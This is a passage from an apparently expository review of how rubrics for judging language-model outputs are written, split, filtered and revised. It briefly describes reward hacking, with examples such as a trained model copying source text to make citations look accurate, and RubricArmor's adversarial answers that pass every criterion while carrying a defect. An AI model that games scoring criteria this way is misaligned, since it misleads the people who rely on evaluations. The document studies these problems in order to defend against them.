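The study gives better evidence that criteria written in advance are incomplete than that criteria never settle. Such criteria can still be a good start, since eight of the nine participants were pleased to find that GPT-4's suggestions, usually based on the prompt alone, reflected the criteria they wanted. The researchers doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, and compare developers to judges in court, who keep meeting new cases. But participants had only 40 minutes, and only three either went back for another round or stopped because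 they were satisfied or tired, so the study has little evidence about how long criteria drift continues.

It also doesn't show that the revised criteria were better. The participant who clarified the hashtag rule probably improved it, but the two who relaxed the proper noun rule may just have lowered their standards to suit GPT-3.5. If a better model gave only proper nouns, the relaxed criterion wouldn't score it any higher.

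### Revising criteria to match human scores

Some methods revise criteria automatically, using a set of outputs that people have already scored. An early example is AutoCalibrate, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, tested with GPT-4. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 sees a few outputs with their human scores and infers the criteria that the scorers might have used. It repeats this with different samples to produce a varied set of drafts.
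2. GPT-4 scores the outputs with each draft, and the program keeps the drafts whose scores correlate best with the human ones.
3. For each of these drafts, GPT-4 sees outputs on which its scores and the human scores strongly disagreed. It then rewrites the draft, for instance by changing a rule, adding one it had missed or making the wording clearer.
4. The program tests the rewritten drafts together with the earlier ones and keeps the best.

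GPT-4's scores correlated better with human scores when it had the calibrated criteria than when it had none. The average correlation rose from 0.578 to 0.638 on NewsRoom and from 0.493 to 0.529 on SummEval, both sets of news summaries. These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from revising the criteria and how much from having any criteria at all.

AutoCalibrate uses the same set of human-scored outputs to draft, select and rewrite its criteria. Some drafts will match the human scores partly by luck, and choosing the best of many drafts favours those drafts. The correlation with human scores is therefore likely to be higher on these outputs than on new ones.

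Criteria drift is also a problem for AutoCalibrate, which Shankar and colleagues name as a method that assumes people's standards are settled. If someone scored the first 20 summaries strictly and the next 20 leniently, the program would look for one set of criteria that explains both sets of scores, and none may exist. Letting scorers revisit their early scores would help, but it would add work to the most expensive part of the method.

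### Consulting experts and users in stages

Human scores show where criteria go wrong but not always why. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users instead wrote and revised the criteria themselves. The lay users had previously received help with nutrition or mathematics. Five language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, did the same task.

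Everyone began with a request to a chatbot, such as a question about breakfast cereal or a student's half-finished equation, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers by language models and revised or added to their criteria.

Before seeing any answers, the experts wrote criteria that drew on their training. One dietitian wanted the chatbot to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. Lay users cared more about presentation and practical matters such as cost. The language models mostly turned the request into general requirements, such as stating the quadratic formula correctly.

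Reading the answers changed what people wrote criteria about. None of the dietitians' initial criteria concerned whether the answer was easy to understand, but they wrote or revised an average of 4.2 such criteria afterwards. They also added criteria in response to specific mistakes. For example, when an answer recommended a diet that one dietitian considered potentially harmful, she added a criterion that ruled it out.

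The language models mostly wrote new criteria about things already in the answers, and rarely about what was missing or wrong. Some conflicted with the experts' criteria. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, while GPT-4o wrote a criterion requiring a breakdown of the next steps. A model that revises criteria this way could turn a fault in the answers into a requirement.

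Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the change was real criteria drift and how much was overfitting, where people fit their criteria too closely to the answers they had just read. Their experiment can't fully answer this because it had no group that revised its criteria without reading the answers. People might have thought of some of the later criteria anyway, given a second chance to think.

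They propose a workflow that limits the influence of the outputs:

- Experts write criteria from the task alone. If there is enough money, they return later to look for errors and omissions in the outputs.
- Lay users contribute criteria during usability tests, which developers often hold anyway.
- Language models suggest basic requirements and help people turn vague preferences into checkable statements, but they do this without seeing outputs.

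This order also leaves a record of what experts wanted before they saw any outputs. If a later criterion is more lenient than an earlier one, its author can ask whether the original was unreasonable or the outputs were not good enough. But nobody has tested the workflow in practice yet, and the researchers didn't check whether criteria from any of the three sources lead to more accurate scores.

### Attacking a rubric with bad answers

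The outputs people read may not reveal a rubric's worst gaps. A model in training is more likely to find them, because it tries many answers and learns to repeat whatever scores well. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to give answers that score well without doing the task properly. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for such answers before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, has language models alternately attack and repair a rubric.

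In each round, an attacker tries to write an answer that passes every criterion but has a serious defect. In one example, a criterion requires the answer to name Paris as the capital of France, and a bad answer does so but places Paris in Asia. The attack succeeds only if a judge passes the answer on every criterion and another model confirms that the defect is real and serious.

A repair model then revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the changes. The reviewer checks that the new rubric detects the defect and keeps the other valid criteria, and that each criterion is atomic, self-contained and distinct from the rest. The models have a record of earlier attacks and repairs. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

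Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini applied them. The table gives the average percentage of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, with ties counting as half.

| How the rubric was made | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the request | 70.1% |
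| Revised after the attacker described possible defects but wrote no answer | 71.7% |
| Revised after the attacker wrote a passing answer with no deliberate defect | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Describing possible defects helped much less than producing a flawed answer that passed. On two of the nine sets, describing defects made the rubrics less accurate than the originals. But neither reduced version included the check that a defect was real, so part of RubricArmor's lead may come from that check.

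The number of criteria hardly changed. On one benchmark, JudgeBench, it rose from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric. This makes the result easier to interpret than EvalLM's, where revision also increased the number of criteria from three to about five. The size of the improvement depended on which model wrote the criteria. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but by only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, whose original rubrics already gave 85.4% accuracy.

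The repaired rubrics were also useful for training. Yang and colleagues used them to train three small models on 2,000 user requests and compared the results with those from other automatically written rubrics. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. On a test that corrects for answer length, the smallest model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with RubricArmor and to 22.8% with the best competing method.

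RubricArmor needs several rounds of model calls for every rubric, and if the model that confirms defects is wrong, the rubric will penalize something harmless. The procedure also tests each repair only on the bad answer, so a repair could make a criterion so rigid that good answers fail, without anyone noticing. The accuracy results suggest that this doesn't usually outweigh the benefit, but a developer could add a few good answers to the test with little extra work.

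### Replacing criteria during training

A sound rubric can become less useful over time. For example, once a model has learned to mention sunlight in every explanation, the criterion "Mentions sunlight" no longer separates its better explanations from its worse ones.

In training, such a criterion has no effect at all under a common method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same request, and each answer $j$ gets a reward $R_j$ based on the criteria it meets. The method then calculates how far each reward is from the average, in standard deviations:

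$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The model becomes more likely to write answers with a positive $A_j$ and less likely to write answers with a negative $A_j$. Suppose four explanations all mention sunlight and two of them also mention water. With a criterion for each, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so $A_j$ is 1, 1, −1 and −1. Without the sunlight criterion, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, but $A_j$ is the same.

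Some training methods therefore change the criteria as the model improves. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, OnlineRubrics. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes another, used to train a model that researches a question online and writes a report.

| | OnlineRubrics | DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent criteria | Written by people | Mostly written by a model from the results of a web search |
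| Added during training | Differences between the current model's answers and an earlier version's | Strengths, new information and common faults in the current answers |
| Retired | Duplicates, and the whole list of added criteria at the start of each step | Added criteria that give every answer the same score, then those with the least variation |

In OnlineRubrics, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to each request and writes criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria remain. They can penalize tricks that the rubric's author didn't foresee, such as announcing in an answer how relevant its advice is.

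Rezaei and colleagues tested the method by scoring the trained models on new requests, using only human-written criteria. On general requests, the average score was 61.0 after training with fixed human criteria and 62.7 or 63.2 with OnlineRubrics, depending on which earlier model provided the comparison. On expert questions, it was 39.2 with fixed criteria and 41.4 or 41.5 with OnlineRubrics. The gain was larger on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares the model's answers with another model's, where the win rate rose from 46.4% to as much as 55.0%. With a correction for length, it rose from 28.0% to 31.5% at best, so much of the larger gain may have come from longer answers.

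DR Tulu's added criteria can reward useful information the model has found or penalize bad behavior, such as copying text from sources to make its citations look accurate. Training without these added criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training continued. Rubric-based training as a whole raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the improvement probably didn't depend on changing the criteria.

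Shao and colleagues keep the added criteria whose scores vary most, but high variation doesn't make a criterion important. The standard deviation of a yes/no criterion peaks at 0.5, when half the answers pass. If a judge can't understand a criterion and passes answers at random, the criterion's standard deviation will be close to 0.5. A criterion that catches a dangerous error in one answer out of eight has a standard deviation of only 0.33, so the program would retire it before the unclear one.

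Criteria that every answer fails are also dropped, although they may describe what the model most needs to learn. Someone who uses a rubric to monitor a finished product has good reason to keep criteria that every output passes. If a new version of the chatbot stops mentioning sunlight, its outputs will start to fail "Mentions sunlight".

### Criteria that fit only the outputs at hand

Criteria based on particular outputs may reflect the quirks of those outputs. Suppose an author reads five good explanations of photosynthesis that all compare a leaf to a kitchen, and adds the criterion "Compares the leaf to a kitchen." This would penalize an equally good explanation that follows a drop of water up from the roots. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that derives scoring rules from outputs, and argues that such rules have to account for every output, including those unlike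 the ones people started with.

The usual remedy is to set some outputs aside before revising the criteria. The author revises the rubric using the other outputs, then checks whether its scores also match human judgements better on the ones set aside. This requires people to judge the extra outputs and leaves the author fewer to learn from. The set-aside outputs also stop being a fair test if the author keeps revising the criteria until they do well on them. Outputs from the same model will share many of its habits, so it is better to set aside some from another model too.

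If there are too few judged outputs to set any aside permanently, the author can leave out one at a time. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) does this for rubrics that check reports, so the decisions that affect a report's score use only the labels of other reports. The paper treats each added, reworded or deleted criterion like a change to computer code, which needs evidence to be accepted. One rule blocks the deletion of a criterion if it is the only one that catches a particular flawed report. The paper also blocks new criteria that wrongly fail sound reports, which is the check that RubricArmor lacks.

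Another of its rules needs no human labels. It forbids deleting or rewording criteria that came from people or from labelled reports, and blocks any new criterion that more than half of all reports fail. It is cruder than a rule that uses labels, because if most reports share a serious fault, it will reject the criterion that detects that fault.

### Comparing scores before and after a revision

Suppose a chatbot's explanations average 4.1 in March. The rubric's author then revises the criteria, and the chatbot's April explanations average 3.6. The chatbot may have got worse, or the new criteria may be stricter.

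Numbering and dating each version of a rubric at least warns readers not to compare scores from different versions directly. *LH-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on long business tasks, publishes two versions of a rubric side by side, one with eight criteria and one with four. Keeping such a record takes almost no effort, but it has to cover the judge as well as the criteria. *Who Drifted* (2026) includes two scoring prompts with the same criteria and five-point scale, but one includes an instruction to choose the lower score when unsure between two. If a developer made that change without recording it, the outputs would seem to have got worse.

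To compare the scores, the author has to apply the new rubric to the old outputs. If the March explanations score 3.5 under the new criteria, the chatbot has improved slightly, to 3.6, and the apparent fall came from the revision. The author must therefore have saved the old outputs and must pay to have them judged again. Rescoring also shows whether the revision had any effect. It may have had none, since the small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested usually gave the same verdict even when they reversed the criterion.

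*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) rescored the same 270 conversations, from nine OpenAI models, with four versions of a rubric. All four versions showed a small drop at GPT-4o and a large rise at GPT-4.1. But the drop was 0.13 points with one version and 0.30 with another, so a developer who scored different models with different versions could have badly misjudged the size of the change.

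Rescoring only some of the outputs after the criteria change can be misleading, because the new scores and the original ones are based on different criteria. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) applied updated grading criteria to old results from the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a test of AI agents. The verdict changed in 77 of 800 cases, and GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

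Rescoring is much more expensive when the judges are people, and their standards can change even when the written criteria don't. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of answers from models that hadn't changed. For 17 of 18 models, voters became significantly more likely over time to say that both answers were bad. The average increase was 1.40 percentage points a month, which could easily be mistaken for a decline in the models.

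Evaluators can correct for this without regrading everything if people keep judging a fixed set of old outputs. When the researchers subtracted the monthly change on pairs that didn't involve a given model, the average increase fell to 0.19 points. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) makes a similar correction for individual scientists, who rated some research ideas twice. It subtracts the change in each scientist's ratings of those ideas from their later ratings of new ones.

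Rescoring old outputs takes up raters' time, and it assumes that their standards have changed equally for old and new outputs. That assumption can easily fail when someone adds a criterion. For example, if none of the old explanations tells a child to look at the sun, rescoring them can't show how much a new rule against that advice lowers the scores of new explanations that give it.

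## Splitting broad criteria step by step

EvalLM's review tool splits a criterion when its description covers several qualities. Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which Shen and colleagues at Meta published in February 2026, splits a criterion when too many sample answers pass it. RRD treats such a criterion as too broad to separate good answers from bad, and has a language model write narrower ones.

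### The procedure

RRD writes a new set of yes/no criteria for each request. In the published experiments it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four sample answers. A language model reads the request and all eight answers, then proposes a first list of criteria.
2. The program checks each criterion against the eight answers. If more than two pass, the model writes exactly two narrower criteria.
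3. The program drops any criterion that favours answers by a weaker model (Llama 3 8B) over answers by a stronger one (GPT-4o).
4. It also drops a new criterion that contradicts an existing one or nearly duplicates it. A near-duplicate is one that contains the existing criterion, falls within it, or shares at least 70% of its meaning with it.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the process stops after 15 rejections.

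A last step sets the weights, which can be equal or can allow for criteria whose verdicts tend to agree.

The limit of two passes in eight is strict. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and a criterion that $k$ answers pass distinguishes the two answers in $k(8-k)$ of those pairs. That is 16 pairs, the maximum, when four answers pass, but only 12 when two pass. RRD splits the criterion that four answers pass and keeps the one that two pass, even though its prompt for writing criteria suggests that a model should fail about half of them.

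### One round on "Engaging and complete"

Suppose RRD has eight sample explanations of photosynthesis, and six of them pass "Engaging and complete". Six is more than two, so the model has to write two narrower criteria. It might propose these:

| Proposed criterion | Explanations that pass | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Names sunlight, water, air, sugar and oxygen. | 4 of 8 | RRD splits it again. |
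| Asks the child to guess, imagine or try something. | 2 of 8 | RRD keeps it. |

If neither new criterion favours the weaker model or overlaps with Clarity, Simplicity or Accuracy, the round has helped, because it has separated two faults that the old criterion combined. At least two of the six explanations that passed the old criterion leave out one of the five things, perhaps oxygen, and the judge had overlooked this because they were lively.

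In the next round, splitting the criterion into its parts can't reduce the number of passes, because no part of a list of requirements is harder to meet than the whole list. The four explanations that name all five things also name oxygen, so at least four will pass "Names oxygen", and probably more. To get down to two passes, the model has to add a requirement that wasn't in the original criterion, such as "Says that leaves have tiny holes that let air in." Nobody asked for this detail, and an explanation for an eight-year-old may be better without it.

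RRD therefore both separates requirements that a judge was lumping together, which is splitting in the ordinary sense, and adds new requirements until few answers meet them. The overlap check favours adding requirements over splitting them, because it counts a narrower version of an existing criterion as a duplicate. Unless the program leaves the original criterion out of that comparison, the check will reject every true part of the original.

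### Accuracy with two older judges

Shen and colleagues tested RRD on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. JudgeBench provided 350 pairs, all by GPT-4o, on hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) provided about 10,200 pairs with votes from users of a public chatbot site. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and each also wrote its own criteria. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

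| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |

Allowing for correlated criteria in the weights raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench a little further, to 73.3%.

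The 42.9% is below chance, and ties may be part of the reason. The judge prefers an answer only if it has the higher total, and two competent answers can easily pass the same few general criteria. If a tie counts as a mistake, longer lists of criteria will look better just because they produce fewer ties.

Both judges date from 2024 and are old by late 2026, and the damage from carelessly written criteria may be partly a weakness of older models. When Qian and colleagues used Qwen3.5-397B, a 2026 model, criteria written from the request alone raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 77.1% to 80.6%. (They also give results for Llama 3.1 405B, but their figures without splitting match the ones above exactly, so they probably aren't a separate test.)

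Most of GPT-4o's improvement on JudgeBench came before any splitting. Writing criteria with sample answers in view added 11.2 points, while splitting and filtering added 3.2, or about 11 pairs out of 350. The gain from splitting and filtering also depends on when the process stops. With equal weights, accuracy was 68.6% when RRD stopped after 5 rejections, 67.4% after 10, 70.0% after 15 and 66.3% after 20. The last figure is slightly below the 66.8% for criteria that RRD hadn't split. The published setting is 15, which scored best of the four on this same test.

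PPE gives better evidence for RRD because it is much larger. On PPE, GPT-4o did worse with unsplit criteria than with none, and splitting and filtering the criteria raised its score from 64.7% to 71.2%. The experiment didn't test splitting and filtering separately, so some of this gain may come from deleting bad criteria.

RRD's criteria also worked as rewards in training. The small model Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% on BiGGen Bench, a broad test of open-ended tasks, before training, 79.2% after training with unsplit criteria, and 81.3% after training with RRD's criteria at equal weights. Shen and colleagues report that rewards rose by up to 160% during training with RRD and by 10 to 20% with earlier methods, but these percentages aren't comparable because each method calculates the reward from its own criteria.

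### Depending on a stronger model

RRD's results depend heavily on who writes the sample answers. Shen and colleagues repeated the JudgeBench test with different writers, keeping GPT-4o as the judge:

| Writers of the sample answers | Accuracy with equal weights |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o only | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% |

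GPT-4o's accuracy without any criteria was 55.6%, so the whole procedure adds 1.8 points when GPT-4o is given only its own sample answers. Shen and colleagues suggest that answers from a different model expose GPT-4o to other ways of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro gets more of these questions right, so GPT-4o can use its answers as examples of correct ones.

One published example that supports this is a law question with ten options, about whether a court can hear evidence of a student's reputation for dishonesty. The prompt forbids criteria that answer the question. Yet one of the final criteria requires the answer to identify an exception for cases where character is directly at issue, which is almost the wording of option F, so a judge with that criterion hardly needs to know any law. Using a stronger model this way is legitimate, but someone who has one could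 also ask it to judge the answers directly.

Like Rubricon's similar test, the check in step 3 relies on a stronger model, so it can delete a good criterion if the stronger model does worse on it. Suppose GPT-4o's explanations of photosynthesis mention chlorophyll without saying what it is, and the weaker model's shorter explanations never use the word. RRD will drop "Uses no technical term without explaining it", although an eight-year-old needs an explanation that meets this criterion.

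Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer the weaker model's answers on caution, brevity, admitting uncertainty or refusing a request. For such tasks they recommend turning the check off, comparing several strong models, or exempting the criteria most likely to point the wrong way. They describe the check as a precaution that RRD doesn't depend on, but they don't report results without it.

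### Basic requirements and over-splitting

Many answers may pass a criterion because it is vague or because it is a basic requirement that competent models meet. All eight answers might pass both "The explanation is good" and "The explanation is safe for a child to follow", and RRD would try to split both. But the safety criterion is already clear, and it will matter a great deal when an explanation does fail it.

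Basic requirements can get lost as the list grows, as one published example shows. A user wanted an email to sell website speed services to online shops and asked for it to be as short as possible. The first list had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a warning against technical jargon. The final list has 30. It drops the word limit, leaving only a vague criterion about concise language, and adds one that requires the email to name technologies such as caching. Others require case studies, statistics, a metaphor and an outline of the whole process. With equal weights, an email that does what the user asked would score lower than a long one.

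Another user asked how Greek thought influenced science. An early criterion penalized answers that credit the Greeks with modern ideas such as peer review, but a criterion in the final list requires the answer to identify the influence of Greek debate on peer review. Another criterion requires the answer to present Greek thought as the start of a "cathedral of knowledge", a phrase that probably comes from one of the sample answers.

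RRD can add extra criteria even when the request is trivial. One puzzle says that there are ten apples today and that someone ate one yesterday, and asks how many are left. The first six criteria adequately cover the answer and its explanation, but RRD added two more that reward answers for turning the explanation into a story.

Shen and colleagues call this over-decomposition, and warn that it can produce criteria that reflect quirks of the sample answers. They guard against this with the overlap check and the limit on rejections. The overlap check missed some obvious cases. The email list has two criteria about ranking higher in search engines, and a list of 33 criteria for an essay about monkeys has two about monkeys in visual art, music and dance.

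Neither safeguard checks whether the user's request calls for the new criterion. The limit on rejections may even be counterproductive, because it stops the process only when the model can no longer produce new criteria. For a request as open as an essay about monkeys, an answer could always mention something else.

Very fine criteria can make evaluation worse even when each one is reasonable. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison on tasks where completeness matters, in which judges that used a detailed rubric to give one overall verdict did better than judges that checked tiny criteria separately. This was because splitting the criteria made it harder to notice what was missing from the answer as a whole.

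A simple precaution would be to mark the basic requirements before the process starts and keep them whatever their pass rate. RRD could still add finer criteria, but it couldn't replace the word limit with them.

### An independent reproduction

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, rebuilt RRD from its published description, because no code was available. They tested it on RubricBench, the 1,147 difficult pairs that Zhang and colleagues collected, with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as both the writer of the criteria and the judge. The last two rows but one of this table compare RRD with their own method, Support Vector Rubrics (SVR):

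| Criteria | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge from the request alone | 59.0% |
| RRD | 57.6% |
| SVR | 82.8% |
| Written by people | 83.1% |

RRD scored 57.63%, slightly worse than criteria that the judge wrote in one attempt. It also took a lot of computation. The program collected 9,176 sample answers, requested narrower criteria 13,981 times and made 273,232 judgements of sample answers, or 238 per pair, before the judge compared the two answers in each pair. On average, about 10 criteria per pair were kept.

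In the breakdown by subject, RRD beat the judge given no criteria by 21 points on chat but trailed it by 4 to 7 points on instruction-following, science, code and safety. These scores don't average to the reported total, so treating them as approximate is safest. The poor result on safety, 52.8% against 60.0%, would make sense if a stronger model's answers are a bad guide to when a chatbot should refuse.

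This reproduction is a reason to doubt that RRD's gains carry over to other judges and harder pairs, but it doesn't refute the original results. The judge, the weaker model and the test set were different, and Sun and colleagues limited the splitting to three levels. They also had a competing method to promote and little reason to get the best possible results from RRD.

### Learning criteria from pairs of answers

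SVR avoids some of RRD's assumptions by learning from 36,591 pairs of answers in which the better one is already known. For each pair, a language model writes criteria that the better answer meets more fully than the worse one. SVR collects these in a bank of about 1,000 criteria and trains a small selector, which uses the words in each new request to pick six criteria for it.

The judge then reads both answers side by side. For each criterion $i$, the program turns its verdict into a number $z_i$ between −1.25 and 1.25, which is positive if it favours the first answer. The overall result is a weighted sum:

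$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i w_i z_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the general importance of the criterion, and $\alpha_i$ is its relevance to this request. The first answer wins if $F$ is positive. During training, the program looks for pairs that $F$ ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin. For these pairs, a model writes new answers that look plausible but are worse than the good one, and the program derives more criteria from them. The method is named after support vector machines, which also learn mainly from cases near the boundary.

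When Sun and colleagues replaced the question "what tells these two answers apart?" with "what makes a good answer?", accuracy fell from 82.8% to 73.5%. This is the clearest evidence that comparing better and worse answers improves criteria. Four other judges using the bank of criteria scored between 77.4% and 82.4% without retraining.

Other results make the 82.8% harder to interpret. Using one criterion per request gives 81.5%, while using six with equal weights gives only 64.3%, so covering many qualities explains little of the method's success on RubricBench. The selector also chose the bank's science criteria only twice and its code criteria 32 times, yet SVR got more than 80% of the pairs right in both subjects, presumably by using general criteria about following the request.

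In many RubricBench pairs, the worse answer is longer or better formatted, so one criterion against padding could decide many of them. On three other benchmarks, SVR averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without criteria.

SVR can also leave out basic requirements. One user asked the model to polish a personal statement for graduate school. SVR ranked a neat list of suggestions above an answer that contained the revised statement, because none of the criteria it applied covered whether the answer had done the task. Most answers in the training pairs probably had done what the user asked, so such a criterion would rarely have distinguished the better answer.

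### Filtering with several judges

Deleting weak criteria may be safer than replacing them with narrower ones. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to test chatbots on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 yes/no criteria with RRD's prompt but without the splitting loop. Three judges from different companies (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4) then applied every criterion to answers by 16 models.

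The program removes four kinds of criteria:

- Trivial: every model passes.
- Impossible: every model fails.
- Misaligned: the two best models fail and the worst one passes.
- Unstable: GPT-4.1 changes its verdict on the same answer when it judges it three times.

The program labels a criterion trivial, impossible or misaligned only if at least two of the three judges agree, which protects against a single judge's mistakes. RRD has no such protection. The filters removed 4,512 criteria, or 34.9%, and left 19 conversations with none.

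| Scoring | Models with the same rank under the two judges that differed most | Average gap between neighbouring models |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 7 of 16 | 2.24 points |
| All criteria | 14 of 16 | 2.22 points |
| Filtered criteria | 16 of 16 | 3.26 points |

Most of the improvement in ranking came from using yes/no criteria. Filtering those criteria settled the last two places, but the test favored the filter because the same judges and models supplied both the filter's data and the final ranking. A fairer test would apply the filtered criteria to models that weren't used to choose them.

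Deleting criteria can by itself explain the 47% wider gap that Malaquias Junior and colleagues present as a gain in the power to tell models apart. Suppose one model passes 8 of 10 criteria and another passes 6, a gap of 20 percentage points. Deleting three criteria that both pass leaves scores of 5 out of 7 and 3 out of 7, a gap of 29 points, although the models still differ on the same two criteria. In *Prosa*, cutting the criteria from 12,920 to 8,408 would widen every gap by 54% if the deleted ones had never distinguished any models.

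The filter for misaligned criteria relies on the same assumption about stronger models as RRD, but applies it more narrowly, only when both top models fail and the bottom one passes. *Prosa* doesn't include a comparison with human judgement, so the judges could agree perfectly because they share a preference that users don't have.

### Other reasons to split

A developer who only wants to know which of two answers is better doesn't need eight samples. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) splits a criterion only if the judge rates the two answers equal on it. The model then writes up to two finer criteria, and the judge compares the answers again. The program also discards any verdict that changes when the order of the answers is swapped.

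On pairs of computer programs, the full method raised a Qwen2.5 judge's accuracy from 60.4% with no written criteria to 66.3%. Methods that scored each answer separately, as RRD does, did worse than the judge with no written criteria. Some of the improvement came from guidance that Li and colleagues derived from human preferences, so splitting on ties accounts for only part of it. A tie can also be correct. If both explanations mention sunlight, looking for a further difference may only turn up one that doesn't matter. Because the criteria depend on the two answers being compared, scores from different pairs aren't comparable.

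Qian and colleagues returned to splitting by meaning in October 2026. Their model starts from "overall response quality", divides it into two to eight branches, and divides each branch again if it contains several requirements that an answer could fail separately. It keeps a single clear requirement whole, however many answers pass it. It would therefore leave "Mentions sunlight" alone but still split "Engaging and complete" in two.

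To test whether such a tree helps a model think of more criteria, they used 1,500 requests with criteria by human experts, half from HealthBench and half from RubricBench. GLM-4.7-Flash wrote criteria either as a tree or as a flat list. A tree takes several calls to the model, so a third condition produced as many flat lists as the tree had calls and averaged their results. Two other models checked what share of the experts' criteria each method covered:

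| Method | Coverage according to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Coverage according to Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| One flat list | 52.2% | 42.1% |
| Average of several flat lists | 56.8% | 41.1% |
| Tree | 57.4% | 43.9% |

The tree also produced slightly more valid criteria that the experts hadn't thought of. But its lead in coverage over the repeated flat lists is only 0.6 points by DeepSeek's count and 2.8 by Llama's. A single list and the average of several lists, which come from the same method, differ by 4.6 points by DeepSeek's count, so the tree's lead seems smaller than the variation in these figures.

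Averaging also wastes the extra lists. Combining five lists and removing the duplicates would cover more than any one list. Qian and colleagues didn't test combining the lists, so the extra calls might have been just as useful without a tree.

### Showing the judge the parent category

A tree might also help the judge interpret a criterion. Suppose the criterion is "Mentions oxygen" and its parent category is "What the plant makes". An explanation that says only that people breathe oxygen passes the criterion as worded, but a judge who also sees the category can tell that it should fail.

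Qian and colleagues took answers that met all of the experts' criteria and edited them to violate one criterion, several in the same category, or several in different categories. The judge had to identify every violated criterion and no others. It used one of three methods: checking each criterion alone, checking each criterion along with its parent categories, or first deciding which categories might contain a fault and then checking only those.

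| Judge | Violated criteria | Criterion alone | With its categories | Category first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | One | 26.8% | 30.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Several, same category | 11.7% | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Several, different categories | 23.9% | 28.2% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | One | 33.9% | 37.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Several, same category | 14.2% | 16.5% | 13.7% |
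| Llama 3.1 405B | Several, different categories | 40.6% | 41.9% | 38.5% |

Showing the categories helped a little in all six cases. Checking categories first never helped, and it was especially bad for DeepSeek when the faults were spread out. If the judge wrongly clears a category, it never checks the criteria inside it, so skipping parts of a rubric to save money is likely to miss faults.

Qian and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the categories mattered by replacing them with unrelated ones from the same level of the tree. Accuracy fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, but never by more than 2 points. For DeepSeek and a single fault, the right categories had raised accuracy by 3.9 points, but swapping them for the wrong ones made almost no difference. In that case at least, most of the benefit must come from something other than what the categories mean, perhaps just a longer prompt.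 Scores are low throughout partly because one wrong verdict on any criterion counts as a failure.

### Selecting criteria by wording and by behaviour

RRD judges a criterion mostly by how sample answers do on it, and EvalLM judges it by its wording. Qian and colleagues compared the two approaches on 750 pairs from RubricBench. For the behavioural test, three models wrote two strong, two medium and two weak answers to each request, and two judges scored all six on each criterion. The program then gave each candidate set of $n$ criteria a value:

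$$U = D - V - 0.10R - 0.02(n-1)$$

$D$ is how much the scores vary from answer to answer, $V$ is how much they vary between judges, and $R$ is the share of pairs of criteria whose scores are almost perfectly correlated. The last term discourages long lists. A set of criteria does well if its scores separate the answers, the judges agree and the criteria don't repeat one another.

| How the criteria were chosen | Invalid choices | Correct choices between two answers |
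|---|---|---|
| No special instructions or selection | Not measured | 48.1% |
| By wording | 0% | 48.4% |
| By behaviour on the six answers | 17.84% | 49.0% |
| By wording, then behaviour | 0% | 49.9% |

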